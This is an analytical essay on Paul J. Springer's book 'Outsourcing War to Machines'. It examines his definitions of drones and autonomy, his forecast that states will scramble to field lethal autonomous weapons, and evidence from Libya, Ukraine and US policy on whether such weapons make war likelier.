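# Paul J. Springer's "Outsourcing War to Machines" (2018): argument and reception

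## The book, its author and the terms it uses

*Outsourcing War to Machines: The Military Robotics Revolution* (2018) is a book by the American military historian Paul J. Springer on how robots are changing war. Springer holds that military robots make it easier for a government to order an attack, because none of its own people are at risk. He expects that the next step will be machines that kill without a human decision, and that rival states will rush to copy them. He thinks a catastrophic war is then likely unless someone acts to prevent it.

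Springer's claim about easier attacks concerns machines that were in wide use when he wrote, but the rest of his argument is a forecast. He states in the preface that no nation had yet fielded a fully autonomous platform with permission to make lethal decisions, except in a defensive role, though he thought the capability to build one already existed. The two parts of the argument need different evidence, which can be hard to see because he calls both kinds of machine "military robots".

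### The author

Springer took his doctorate at Texas A&M University in 2006. His first book, *America's Captives* (2010), is on a subject far from robots, the United States' treatment of prisoners of war. From 2006 to 2009, during the worst of the fighting in Iraq, he taught at the US Military Academy at West Point. He recalls in the preface that most of his cadets went to a war zone within a year of graduating, and that too many of them did not come home. He believes this weighed on him and helped push him to take a new post at the Air Command and Staff College, the Air Force's school for mid-career officers in Alabama. When he told his dissertation adviser, the historian Brian Linn, about the move, Linn suggested that he start studying subjects the Air Force cares about, which included robots.

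Springer is a teacher who has lost students, so he has some reason to take seriously the case for sending machines to war instead, and he does. He writes that supporters and opponents of military robots are both correct. Supporters see a chance of bloodless war, while opponents think the robots wear away the natural barriers to starting a war.

Springer works for the Air Force but does not write on its behalf. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, carries the usual notice that his opinions are not the policy of the Air Force or the Defense Department. He gave the same disclaimer in the slides for a 2015 lecture and added that the views only marginally reflected his own. The disclaimer matters in his case because he has publicly criticized the United States for investing in "high technology killing machines" while refusing to consider limits on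 them.

That criticism comes from *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* (IEDs are improvised explosive devices, typically roadside bombs), an essay he wrote in April 2015 for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank where he is a senior fellow. The essay is the closest thing to a first draft of the book's argument. He had already published a handbook, *Military Robots and Drones* (2013), which opens with a section defining robots and drones. In September 2015 he gave a public lecture at the institute on the essay's theme. The essay and the lecture treat robots and cyber war as one revolution, while the book's title mentions only robotics.

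Springer became chair of his college's research department in 2015, and he blames that job for "ridiculous delays" in the manuscript. Praeger, an imprint of the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, published the hardback on February 16, 2018. In 2020 he discussed the subject with Jacqueline Whitt, a professor of strategy at the US Army War College, in the podcast *AI on the Battlefield*, where he explained several of his terms more fully. Bloomsbury issued a paperback on November 30, 2023. Both editions have 280 pages, so the paperback is probably an unrevised reprint with forecasts from 2018 or earlier.

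### Structure and method

The book has eight chapters. It opens with "The Revolution Has Arrived" and a brief guide to revolutions, and later chapters deal with automation in battle, the law, morality and competition between countries. The last chapter is "The Road Map". The chapters follow both chronology and theme, according to the publisher's description, and a photo essay accompanies them.

Springer explains his method with a joke in which a historian, asked how many historians it takes to change a light bulb, begins with Edison in 1879. He writes that most of the book likewise puts military robots into historical context. He thinks that too many other books on the subject have "utterly failed" to do this, leaving readers with the impression that the machines suddenly appeared over Afghanistan and began firing missiles at terrorists.

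In the 2015 essay, he starts the history of military robots with the Kettering Bug, an American flying bomb of the First World War. It flew straight for a set number of minutes, then its engine cut out and it fell. It had a range of fifty miles but rarely came down within a mile of its target. He then discusses the German V-1 of 1944 and the camera-carrying target aircraft that the United States sent over China during the Vietnam War. The Chinese shot down a number of those aircraft but had no captured pilot to put on display. The United States was thus using such aircraft to avoid the political damage of a lost pilot long before the campaign against al Qaeda.

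Springer contends in the book that the conflict with al Qaeda created the conditions for rushing robots to the battlefield, with little thought for the long-term consequences. His own dates support a narrower claim. The Predator, the best known of the American remotely piloted aircraft, entered service in 1995 and flew surveillance over the Balkans. The military tested Hellfire missiles on it in 2001, and over the following years regularly used it to kill al Qaeda's leaders. So the United States already had the Predator, and the war gave it a reason to arm the aircraft and use it widely. Iraq added another reason. In the essay, Springer describes how roadside bombs became the insurgents' most effective weapon and how public support for the war fell as casualties rose, which led American planners to look for ways to fight that put fewer soldiers at risk.

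Springer is more guarded about the future, at least in the body of the book. He doubts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions will prove very accurate, calls all prediction fickle and writes that his book "does not pretend to have the answers". It aims to help with the questions of how military robotics got to its present state, where it is probably heading and what might happen. This modesty fits poorly with the preface, in which he calls autonomous weapons "likely to trigger a catastrophic conflict". The preface is the better standard for judging him, because there he commits himself to a claim that events could contradict.

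### Drones, robots and remotely piloted aircraft

"Drone" is the press's word for the aircraft that made military robots famous, and Springer thinks it is the wrong one. A drone in his definition is a machine that follows its instructions with no autonomy at all, whatever is going on around it. A target that flies a preset route so that gunners can practice on it is a drone. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are not, because a human operator controls them and must deliberately act before they can fire. His objection is partly moral. To call such a machine a drone, he argues, lets the operator off grammatically, as though airstrikes just happened. (The word is hard to avoid all the same, and it appears in the titles of both his 2013 handbook and his 2015 essay.)

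His preferred term for the Reaper is *remotely piloted aircraft*: an aircraft with no one aboard, which a person flies from somewhere else.

He defined a *robot* for Whitt as a machine that senses its surroundings and decides how to behave based on what it senses. His usual example is the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a very large American reconnaissance aircraft. It tracks its altitude, airspeed, the weather and nearby aircraft, and it corrects its own flight path. But its commanders choose its missions, and people control the sensors, which are the reason for the flight.

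The Reaper is hard to place under this definition, since a human pilot makes the decisions that matter. In his 2015 lecture slides, Springer had a separate category for such machines, the "robotic system", which has a limited ability to make decisions but remains under an operator's command. The book is less strict and counts the Predator and the Reaper among "armed military robots". This matters in the preface, where his evidence that robots have weakened restraints on the use of force consists of strikes by remotely piloted aircraft. That evidence bears on what happens when a government can attack without risking its pilots, but not directly on machines that choose their own targets.

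### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Springer defines autonomy as the amount of decision-making that a machine may do without human intervention. He borrows a scale of ten levels from a group of engineers led by Kenzo Nonami. A machine at the first level is only guided remotely, as the Pioneer aircraft was in 1986. At the second level it also monitors and reports its own condition, as the Predator did from 1995. At the third it must also adapt to failures and flight conditions. Springer places the Global Hawk, from 1998, at this third level, though it was one of the most independent aircraft in American service.

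A reader commenting on War Room's page for the podcast suggested that land mines have always been autonomous weapons. According to a reply, most are only automatic, because one condition, such as enough pressure on a plate, sets them off. To count as autonomous, a mine would need several possible courses of action and the ability to pick one without outside input.

For weapons, the book uses a simpler classification based on the person's role. A *human in the loop* (Springer writes "man-in-the-loop") must give a positive command before the machine can do anything lethal, as with the Reaper. With a human *on* the loop, the machine does most of the work itself and a person can take over if necessary. His example is again the Global Hawk, which is a little strange in a classification of armed robots because it carries no weapons. The remaining category is "man-out-of-the-loop". In the 2015 essay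 he wrote that many theorists see a robot with authority to kill without an operator's permission as the true point of no return.

The Phalanx fits these categories less neatly. It is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980 to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and it fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Its targets move too fast for a human gunner, so the gun has to be fully automated, as Springer points out, even with an operator standing by who will "hopefully intervene" if something goes wrong. That operator is nominally on the loop, but a supervisor who cannot react in time has little control, and the label does not specify how much time the supervisor has.

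Springer defined a *fully autonomous weapon* to Whitt as one that chooses when, where and how to use lethal force, with no outside input after its original programming. He thinks several such systems have been in service for years. The American Patriot missile battery has a mode in which it fires on targets by itself. Israel's Iron Dome tracks incoming rockets, works out where each will land and intercepts only those likely to hit populated areas. These defensive weapons fire mostly at other machines and do not trouble him much. He worries about machines that are fully autonomous, lethal and offensive in purpose, a combination he calls the *dark triad*, but he is comfortable with any two of the three.

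He told Whitt that the United States had designed such machines but not fielded them. His example was LOCAAS, a 1990s American project for a flying munition that would search for and attack Soviet-designed military hardware. He said it worked badly because it lacked the processing power to track which targets it had already struck, so it kept hitting the same ones. He thought 25 years of progress in computing had solved that problem.

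Springer also separates a robot's external limits from its internal ones, which makes all these categories less stable than they look. External limits come from the robot's construction. The Predator is light, so it burns little fuel, but it carries little and copes poorly with some weather, and getting a bigger payload meant designing the Reaper. Internal limits come mostly from software, and an update can change them. Whether a weapon waits for permission to fire can be an internal limit. The Patriot already has a setting for it, and in the 2015 essay Springer noted that the Talon SWORDS, a tracked robot that can carry machine guns under remote control, could in theory operate autonomously. "In the loop" therefore often describes how a force has chosen to run a machine at a particular time, and an outsider may be unable to tell this from the hardware, which is a problem for anyone who wants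 to limit autonomous weapons.

### Revolution in military affairs

The "revolution" in the subtitle refers to a *revolution in military affairs* (RMA), which Springer defines in his lecture slides as an innovation in technology, doctrine or strategy that changes warfare so deeply that earlier ways of fighting become obsolete. A period of asymmetry follows, in which those who have the innovation can beat those who lack it, and then nearly everyone adopts it.

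His standard example is gunpowder, which he illustrates with the lengths of nine sieges. Before cannon became effective, Calais held out for 12 months (1346–47), Cherbourg for 7 (1418) and Rouen for 6 (1418–19). Around 1450, Harfleur fell in 17 days, Bayeux in 16 and Blaye in 5. Engineers then learned to build fortresses that could withstand artillery, and sieges became long again: 7 months at Haarlem (1572–73), 12 at Leiden (1573–74) and 9 at Breda (1624). Nine hand-picked sieges are weak evidence, and artillery was not the only reason for the quick French victories, since the English garrisons in Normandy were also weak by 1449. Still, the figures illustrate Springer's point that cannon gave attackers an enormous but temporary advantage.

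If widespread adoption is part of the definition of an RMA, then by calling military robots an RMA Springer is already predicting that other states will copy them, and the label cannot be evidence for that prediction. He needs separate reasons to think that states will want these weapons badly enough to give up human control over them, especially since he told Whitt that autonomy is the element of the dark triad furthest from how armed forces prefer to operate.

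## Why Springer expects states to field autonomous weapons

Springer argues that a revolution in military affairs ruins whoever adopts it last, that autonomous weapons have advantages in battle, and that once one state has attacked with them, others will rush to build their own. Each claim could be true even if the next were false. For example, an army might see the advantages of autonomous weapons and still not want them.

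### Gunpowder and the danger of being late

In the 2015 essay, Springer writes that being first in an RMA is not always a lasting advantage, because the costs can be prohibitive, but that being last is "almost always a recipe for disaster". He again uses gunpowder as his example. The Chinese had it by the eleventh century and it reached Europe in the thirteenth, but early firearms were heavy, inaccurate and very slow to fire, and they usually failed in bad weather. European armies had to develop volley fire and new formations to compensate. By the sixteenth century, armies with guns had conquered the Aztecs and the Incas, and states that could not adapt "simply ceased to exist".

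The nine sieges in Springer's slides roughly indicate how long such an advantage lasts. The three from before cannon became effective averaged a little over eight months, the three from around 1450 less than two weeks, and the three from after engineers redesigned fortresses more than nine months. These figures suggest that besiegers lost the entire advantage of cannon within about 120 years.

But the figures compare attackers with walls, while the argument is about states that adopt early or late. Henry V's army had cannon at Harfleur in 1415, yet a few years later his forces still needed seven months to take Cherbourg and six to take Rouen. By 1450 the French had better guns and organized them better, which fits Springer's view that an RMA is the sum of changes in technology, doctrine and strategy. Artillery also didn't decide every siege on the list. Hunger forced Calais and Breda to surrender,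 and Leiden never fell, because the Dutch flooded the country around it and relieved the town by boat.

The Aztecs and Incas are better evidence about late adopters, although smallpox and Spain's local allies contributed much to their defeat. The historian Geoffrey Parker provides the best support for the claim that rivalry spreads weapons. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his account, Europe had no dominant power, so its states fought continually and adopted useful technology wherever it came from. That is why Europeans adopted a Chinese invention more completely than the Chinese did. If Parker is right, how fast a weapon spreads depends largely on how much military pressure its potential buyers face.

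If, as Springer argues, fielding autonomous weapons first has serious drawbacks and fielding them last is ruinous, a sensible government will try to do neither. It will do the research, keep its legal options open and wait for another state to go first. The theory therefore predicts a long lull in which no state fields the weapons, followed by a rush, so the lull alone does not refute it.

### What a weapon gains from having no operator

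Springer's clearest cases for autonomy are defensive weapons. The Phalanx, the Patriot and Iron Dome all shoot at targets that arrive too fast for a person to track, which is enough to explain why states gave up some control over these weapons. Since 2003 American forces have also used a land version of the Phalanx, the Centurion, against rockets, mortar rounds and artillery shells. In the book's first chapter, *The Revolution Has Arrived*, Springer credits the software that controlled the Patriot with considerable success in 1991, though less than some press reports suggested. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with an autonomous mode that a human supervises.

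Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in an attack, since the attacker usually chooses when to strike, but it could still matter in a very large battle. Klare (2018), reviewing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, describes Pentagon officials who imagined a war with China or Russia involving too many planes, missiles, tanks and ships for people to track at once.

In a 2020 conversation with Whitt, Springer listed other attractions of robots. They have no morale problems, they do not desert, and a programmer can change what they do. These advantages are real, and they are reasons to take people off the battlefield. They do not settle whether a person should still choose the targets, because a remotely piloted aircraft does not desert either.

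His swarm example is closer to an argument for autonomy itself. He told Whitt that about a hundred robots could map a city the size of Chicago in a week if each followed three commands: move around and report what you see, stay away from other robots, and keep moving, backtracking if you get trapped. Nobody has to plan a route for each machine. Engineers take the idea from animals such as flocking birds, whose complicated maneuvers come from very simple rules. This appeals to armies because the number of machines they can use is no longer limited by the number of pilots they have.

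Mapping is much easier than attacking, though, and the three commands would not help a robot tell a tank from a tractor. Springer thinks machines that share data could now avoid the repeated strikes that spoiled LOCAAS, the American tank-hunting munition. Sharing data would not help if the machine had misidentified the target.

He seems to contradict himself on cost. In 2015 he argued that the "low cost of entry" made it very unlikely that the first adopters could lock in their lead. In 2020 he called the start-up costs "enormous" and said that only making more copies was easy. The two statements are compatible if rivals can skip most of the start-up costs by buying, stealing or imitating a design. But his 2020 remark seems to be about a builder making more of its own machines, which doesn't help a rival that has yet to design one.

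When Springer wrote, robotic weapons were already cheap to acquire, at least in the form of small remotely guided aircraft. The first chapter describes a 2017 attack on a Ukrainian ammunition depot at Balakliya, in which a slightly modified commercial quadcopter delivered a thermite grenade. The resulting explosions destroyed about $1 billion of ordnance and forced 20,000 people to evacuate. Springer counts at least four such attacks on Ukrainian depots and says Russian operatives almost certainly carried them out. A person flew the aircraft each time, so the attacks show that a state can adopt robotic weapons cheaply without giving up any control.

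The evidence that fits Springer's thesis least well is his own remark to Whitt that autonomy runs against the way armed forces prefer to operate, and that seizing control is arguably the first objective in war. He thinks the tactical advantages are attractive enough to overcome this reluctance. But the defensive weapons suggest only that armed forces hand over the decision when a person could not make it in time. If so, autonomy in attack should appear where something other than lack of time makes human control impossible, and there is less reason to expect it to spread just because it works.

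### The scramble and the Harpy

Springer writes in the preface that autonomous weapons will probably be so effective when they reach the battlefield that other nations "will scramble to produce their own variants". This forecast depends on his statement that, as of 2018, no nation had fielded a fully autonomous lethal platform except for defense.

The Harpy makes that statement hard to defend. It is an Israeli *loitering munition*, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case a radar, and then dives into it. According to Korea Peace Now (2020), a group that campaigns for peace on the Korean Peninsula, operators program the Harpy to fly over a set area, where it can detect, attack and destroy targets without human intervention. South Korea bought 100 of them in 1997, two decades before Springer wrote his preface.

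It would be inconsistent for Springer to reply that the Harpy is a munition and not a platform, or that it attacks equipment and not people, because LOCAAS, his example of the dark triad, was also a munition that hunted equipment. Radars also have crews, and an air force destroys radars to clear the way for its bombers, which is a clearly offensive purpose. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the US military had also deployed munitions that could complete an attack on their own after a person fired them (CNAS 2021).

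Offensive autonomous weapons already existed, and no scramble followed. China bought the Harpy in the 1990s and by 2017 was displaying a weapon that closely resembled it, the ASN-301, but this copying went at the ordinary pace of the arms trade. The most likely explanation is that radars are unusually easy targets because they broadcast their position. Vehicles and people don't, so a weapon that hunts them needs much better target recognition. Springer remarks in the first chapter that few autonomous systems were operational nearly three decades after a 1989 forecast that most military AI projects would fail in the near term. The scramble he expects would therefore not begin until a weapon can reliably find a wide range of targets.

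### Libya and the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that such a weapon has already been used in combat concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, the year before, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and attacked them with remotely piloted aircraft or with lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link.

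Many newspapers took this to be the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack, and it listed no one whom a Kargu-2 had killed. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the aircraft's machine-learning software. After the headlines, its chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* mentions a Turkish plan to send a fleet of autonomous Kargus against Syrian forces in early 2020, but the plan does not show how anyone used the weapon.

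There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not that it was used autonomously there. Rivalry between states also explains little about its origins, since STM marketed it for counterterrorism and asymmetric warfare against insurgents.

### Ukraine and radio jamming

The war in Ukraine is a much better test, because both sides are under heavy pressure and either would have reason to use a decisive autonomous weapon. Ukraine produced about four million robots in 2025, and drones cause 75 to 85 percent of the casualties in the frontline zone (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, 2026). But people fly most of these machines. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, believes the war amounts to a new RMA, but even he calls fully autonomous weapons "still immature" and says autonomy supplements human judgment more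 often than it replaces it (*The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2026).

The autonomy that Ukraine does use is mostly *terminal guidance*, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Horowitz and his co-authors, all former Pentagon officials or advisers, give the example of the TFL-1, which can continue to the chosen target if the data link fails. Under Springer's classification, a human is still in the loop. Since the 1990s, the American Javelin missile has flown itself to a target that a soldier selected, but this kind of guidance now works on cheap aircraft in large numbers.

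Jamming is the main reason for states to field autonomous weapons. It cuts the link between pilot and drone, often near the target, but a drone that can finish the attack alone is still useful. Rivalry matters only because each side is trying to defeat the other's countermeasures, and no state had to see a successful autonomous weapon and decide to copy it.

Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which keeps a human in control. Zagorodnyuk describes how both sides are trying to pilot drones remotely over ever greater distances, and in February 2026 Ukraine had to restrict Russia's use of Starlink satellite links on long-range drones. The use of cable suggests that neither army wants autonomy for its own sake. This is good evidence for Springer's remark that armed forces dislike giving up control, and it counts against his expectation that they will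 soon do so.

There was a scramble for weapons in the war in Ukraine, but the weapons are mostly remotely piloted or preprogrammed. The essay *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) describes Russia as "scrambling" to match Ukraine's drones through billion-dollar deals with Iran. Russia has attacked Ukraine with Iran's long-range Shahed since late 2022, and by early 2026 was sometimes sending almost a thousand a night. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it is one of the few famous "drones" that fit Springer's definition of the word. In December 2025, US Central Command announced a squadron armed with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modeled on the Shahed.

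This supports Springer's claims that rivals will quickly imitate a robot that works and that entry is cheap. Horowitz and his co-authors put the cost of the Hornet, an American-supplied drone, at under $10,000. In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components, so Ukraine could start without first building an industry. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are improving quickly. That would fit what Springer says about fortresses.

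### Russia and China

There is less evidence of Russian autonomy than the publicity suggests. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* lists the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, among weapons with AI-driven autonomy, but in Syria in 2018 it depended on remote operators, who repeatedly lost contact with it. The V2U attack drone is a stronger candidate. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. If that description is accurate, the V2U belongs in the dark triad. But the description comes from Russia's enemy, and a drone that carries target-recognition software does not necessarily attack without approval. Since the V2U appeared on a heavily jammed front, jamming again explains it at least as well as a wish to match someone else's weapon.

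The public evidence on China is more about preparation and sales than use. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper was repeating a sales claim, so his statement shows only how the companies marketed the drones. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics & Peace, reports that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centers and may benefit from the data Russia has gathered in Ukraine. It also reports that the United States leads in autonomy software and that China's army has not fought a war since 1979. That lack of recent experience gives the army good reason to wait and study wars fought by others.

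### The United States

American policy has never banned autonomous weapons. They are governed by Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review some kinds of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The policy left the United States free to develop autonomous weapons, as one would expect of a state that wanted to be neither the first nor the last to field them.

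Rivalry is clearest in American procurement. In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing China's advantage in numbers. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. A later program, drone dominance, had ordered 22,320 systems by mid-2026 and received fewer than 3,000, according to Horowitz and his co-authors. A system can count as "autonomous" in these programs just by navigating on its own, so the totals are weak evidence of whether people or machines would choose the targets.

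Policy began to change faster in 2026. On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, to review it every year after that. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons". Congress was drafting its own rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the Senate's interest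 to unease over the administration's changes.

Hegseth has meanwhile been reorganizing the Pentagon to manage these weapons. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July he created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later set deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In a monograph for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) considers using the weapons to strike critical targets, provide protection and deny terrain to an enemy.

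The most direct sign of Springer's mechanism is the June 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. Humans still initiate actions under the revised rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. This account needs some caution because its source, *Pentagon Allows AI a Greater Role in Future Military Target Selection* (Sputnik, 2026), is a Russian state outlet's Chinese-language summary of Western press reports. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the changes to a study lasting several years.

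If the account is accurate, the United States is planning for autonomous weapons before any rival has shown that they work, but Springer expected states to copy a proven weapon. Scharre's 2018 view is closer to what the account describes. He thought the main rationale for building fully autonomous weapons was the assumption that others might, and he warned that this assumption could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

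## Whether autonomous weapons make war worse, and whether they can be banned

Springer has two reasons for thinking that robots make war worse, only one of which involves autonomy. The other applies to any weapon that keeps its owner's soldiers out of danger. In the preface, he writes that because robots make an armed attack so easy, they also make it "infinitely more likely".

### Reagan's raid and later strikes

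As evidence, Springer compares presidents. Ronald Reagan and his closest advisers spent weeks discussing the possible consequences of the 1986 airstrikes on Libya, knowing they would be risking the pilots' lives, and then approved a single night of bombing against specific targets. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump could attack individuals almost anywhere with remotely piloted aircraft, and Springer counts airstrikes in at least a dozen countries, "none of them an active conflict zone". He admits it is hard to say how much each president struggled with the decision, but he thinks the aircraft undeniably eroded any prohibition on such attacks.

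The count is hard to reproduce. The usual list is Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Somalia, Syria and Yemen, and several of those countries were plainly at war. The targets and legal basis also changed along with the aircraft. Reagan attacked a state, while his successors mostly hunted members of armed groups under a law that Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks. Bill Clinton had also fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, so presidents could attack without risking a pilot before the Predator carried weapons.

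Springer made a better argument to Whitt, about the War Powers Resolution. This 1973 law requires a president to notify Congress after sending American forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Springer pointed out that a president who sends only machines might not have to notify Congress. In practice, presidents have used the low risk to American forces mainly to get around the 60-day limit. Obama notified Congress of the Libya campaign in 2011, then argued that it could continue without approval, partly because American forces faced so little danger. The Trump administration argued much the same in 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Both arguments are close to what Springer feared.

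### Experiments on public support

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke tried to measure how much the lack of risk to American personnel matters to the public. They had more than 3,000 Americans read a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The story had twelve versions, each read by about 300 people, which combined one of three means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with one of four purposes (hitting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a threat to oil shipments or saving a government from overthrow). The drone versions stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

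Readers supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the purpose, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft except when the purpose was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, about as large as the difference in support between men and women. Average support for drone strikes was just below "somewhat approve" on a four-point scale, and support for the alternatives was only a little lower. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public toward an attack but were unlikely to make wars much more frequent.

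Even this small effect may come from something other than the soldiers' safety. People who learn that the government has chosen drones may infer something about the conflict, such as that it would be unusually dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, addressed this by telling participants that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or troops. In three experiments, support no longer differed between the two. Surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany did find a preference for drone strikes, but information about the reduced risk to troops did not significantly change it.

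These results are about the public, and Springer's claim is mostly about presidents. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites research in which presidents and national security officials were also more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. So Springer's claim probably holds in a weaker form than "infinitely more likely". Springer told Whitt that Americans will accept heavy casualties if they believe the objective justifies them. If so, robots matter most for attacks that few people would think worth a soldier's life. The strikes on al Qaeda's affiliates fit that description much better than a major war does.

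Autonomy would add little to any of this. Walsh and Schulzke observe that a Reaper pilot is already far from the battlefield, and that a more advanced machine cannot make the pilot any safer.

### Losing a machine

An attack that is easier to order may still be less likely to grow into a war. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience to play through a crisis between two invented countries, in which the hostile one shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft. He divided them into seven teams and gave each half an hour to recommend a response. In four teams' scenario, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. None of those teams recommended a military strike, and one reached the consensus that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams had lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard, and all three recommended a strike. If the type of aircraft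 had made no difference, the chance that the three strike recommendations would all come from those three teams would have been 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also favored milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Governments have behaved similarly. Russia ignored it when Turkey destroyed one of its drones in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later. After Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack.

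Seven games is a small sample, and the players were not the elected politicians who would make the final decision. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that governments may shoot at drones more readily because they expect little retaliation. The bigger limitation for Springer's argument is that these games were about losing a machine. An autonomous weapon that kills people gives the victims' government as much reason to retaliate as any other weapon would.

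### What happens when the machines run out

Some supporters of robots hope that machines will do the fighting and the losing side will concede when its machines are gone. In the 2015 essay, Springer compares these supporters with three early theorists of air power, Hugh Trenchard, Billy Mitchell and Giulio Douhet. By his account, they expected aircraft to fight for control of the sky, after which the loser would surrender rather than face unopposed bombing. Germany and Japan instead kept fighting while their cities burned. Springer expects a robot war to go the same way, "from a contest to a slaughter". He told Whitt that the winner might have to use its machines against the other side's population to force a surrender, and that the result could effectively be a genocide.

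The analogy is reasonable for wars of national survival, which Springer singled out in the interview, but not for every war. Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing and no ground invasion. An air force that controls the sky can already slaughter a population if its government orders it to, so it is not obvious what robots would change.

Springer's best answer is that robots are obedient, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse to commit a massacre. He imagines politicians with an army of "machine mercenaries" that follow orders whether or not they are constitutional, and a president who only has to command, no longer to lead. This is his other reason for expecting robots to make war worse, and it does depend on autonomy, because a remotely piloted aircraft still needs a pilot who is willing to fire.

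Nuclear weapons make the scenario less likely. Springer has in mind wars between first-world powers, many of which have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. A government whose people faced slaughter would probably threaten to use them. The war in Ukraine didn't fit the scenario either, because people were the targets from the start, with no opening contest between machines.

In the preface, Springer forecasts an even larger, catastrophic conflict. He expects autonomous weapons and governments' greater willingness to use force to start a war that quickly spreads around the globe if nobody takes preventive measures. He gives no date. No such war had happened by late 2026, but the weapons were not in general use. According to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that strike independently had appeared in only a few instances.

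The forecast would seem much more credible if an autonomous weapon attacked without orders during a crisis and the other side responded with a wider attack. It would seem less credible if rival powers kept large numbers of these weapons for years and their crises stayed local. The war in Ukraine is mild evidence against it, because Russia invaded with well over 100,000 soldiers, so its government evidently did not need robots to overcome a fear of casualties.

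### Punishing a machine

Springer wants a person to make the final decision to kill because nobody can punish a machine for a mistake. This is a large part of his objection to the dark triad. He also doubts that commanders would be accountable for a misbehaving robot the way they might be for a misbehaving soldier.

Springer illustrated this for Whitt with My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed about 400 civilians in 1968. Lieutenant William Calley, who led the massacre, spent only a few years under house arrest. Springer argued that if the law can barely punish a man for that, it has no way to account for a machine that malfunctions and does the same.

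But My Lai is an awkward example, because human accountability failed there almost completely, with Calley the only man convicted. A better reason to want people present is that one of them tried to stop the massacre. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. A robot in Calley's platoon would not have felt the soldiers' anger, but it would also have had no conscience to make it intervene as Thompson did.

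### The gun and the toilet fan

Springer's other example was a "very famous incident" in South Africa about ten years before the interview. As he tells it, military leaders were in bleachers watching an automated anti-aircraft gun shoot down target drones. In its autonomous mode, the gun turned toward the bleachers and opened fire because it had misidentified the fan in a portable toilet as a target.

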